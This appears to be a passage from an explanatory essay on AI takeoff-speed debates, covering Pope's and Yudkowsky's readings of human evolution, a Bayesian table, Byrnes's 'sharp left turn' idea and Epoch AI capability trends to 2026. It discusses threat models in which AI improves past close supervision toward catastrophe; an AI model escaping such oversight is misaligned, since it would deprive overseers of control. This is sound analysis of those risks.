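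Pope answered that the way evolution works made a steady rise in human capability almost impossible. Once humans could pass on what they learned, a jump was bound to follow, whether or not intelligence tends to jump in other settings. He also argued that more learning usually brings more progress, but that its effect depends on the system. It should continue the existing trend in AI, but produce a jump in a species that suddenly begins to keep what it learns.

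Bayes's rule can express their disagreement in numbers. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the idea that intelligence generally improves in jumps, and that a human jump was certain if the idea is true. Let r be the chance that humans would have made the jump even if it is false. The new probability is:

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × r)

| Chance of a human jump anyway, r | New probability that intelligence generally jumps |
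|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope puts r close to 100%, which leaves the original 20% unchanged. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump that certain would be no evidence, but he doesn't think it was that certain. Christiano similarly says that the more plausible his explanation was beforehand, the less we can learn from the human case about intelligence in general.

The evidence from human evolution suggests that r is well below 100%. Neanderthals had large brains and probably inherited cumulative culture, but they died out without expanding on the scale that *Homo sapiens* later did. Even *Homo sapiens* took nearly 290,000 years to begin farming. But several separate populations developed farming within a few thousand years once the climate became stable, so a jump may have been very likely under the right conditions. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the human case is some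 evidence, though perhaps weak.

### Why brain size cannot settle the dispute

Pope and Yudkowsky can both accept that hominin brains grew smoothly. Pope argues from this that AI models should also improve smoothly as they get larger. But Yudkowsky attributes most of the human advantage to how the brain works, which skull volume doesn't show. He takes the brain's long growth as a sign that extra tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably because its wiring was improving.

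A perfectly smooth rise in individual ability would not settle the disagreement between Pope and Yudkowsky either. In the example where copying accuracy rises steadily from 93% to 95%, the number of skills shrinks at first and then grows enormously. Pope would stress the steady rise in each learner, and Yudkowsky would stress the enormous change in what the population can do. A large, sudden increase in brain size would have counted against Pope, but its absence doesn't count against Yudkowsky.

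### Byrnes: learning without a teacher

In his 2025 review, Byrnes argues that Pope explains only part of how human knowledge grew. Byrnes lists three ingredients: people produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope concentrates on how much people can share. Without selection, a population that shares more will also pass on more nonsense.

Byrnes illustrates this with mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new information. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved this way, because the rules of chess determined who had won each game. Proof-checking software can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. Business strategy and philosophy lack such feedback, so people rely partly on a sense of whether an idea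 is plausible and consistent with what they already know, and this sense improves with practice.

For the same reason, Byrnes rejects Pope's suggestion that the supply of new data would limit how fast AI could improve. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of experiments, and many discoveries come from published data that nobody had analysed well.

Byrnes had already said in a comment on Pope's essay that the language models of 2023, unlike the mathematicians, could not keep improving on their own. In 2025 he still thought that publicly available models lacked the full combination to any significant degree, but said this could soon change. He calls the point when AI systems gain this combination the "sharp left turn".

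The evolutionary premise is that human brains hardly changed over the 100,000 years in which people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. The early separation of southern Africans from everyone else supports this, though it doesn't rule out small genetic changes since. Even if selection did improve brains over that time, the argument would still hold for the period since 1800, because human genes could not have changed enough since then to account for modern science and industry.

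Byrnes prefers an invented story to the usual comparison with evolution. In the story, a designer called Ev sets up the first human societies, leaves for 100,000 years and returns to find a civilisation that Ev never planned. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses this story to reconcile his view with Pope's. It attributes the danger to letting a learning process run for a long time without close supervision, whether or not generations of learners die along the way. Companies could reduce that danger by checking AI systems often while they learn.

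In a later discussion of models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, one commenter asked whether these models repeat the pattern found in evolution, with a lot of learning between occasional corrections from training. Another replied that training can correct the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection cannot encode what an animal saw in its offspring's genes. The model also keeps what it learned in earlier training, so it does not begin each problem like a newborn.

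### Measured progress up to late 2026

Christiano expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, far above the present rate of roughly 3%, so nobody can yet say whether he is right. Capabilities have meanwhile risen fairly steadily. On the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 and 150 in August 2025. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an undated Epoch AI page with data to December 2025, finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's September 2026 update gives a similar pace of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress seems to have sped up in 2024, with no large step since, which fits Christiano's expectation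 of continuous progress.

A steady rise in an index of AI ability doesn't prove that AI's impact will also be steady, and Yudkowsky disputes that it will be. An AI system that completes 95% of a job may save little work if a person still has to check everything, while one that completes all of it can replace the whole process. Smooth progress in ability could therefore bring an abrupt change in what AI does. Ordinary economic growth doesn't settle the dispute either, because Yudkowsky also expects it to continue until shortly before a catastrophe.
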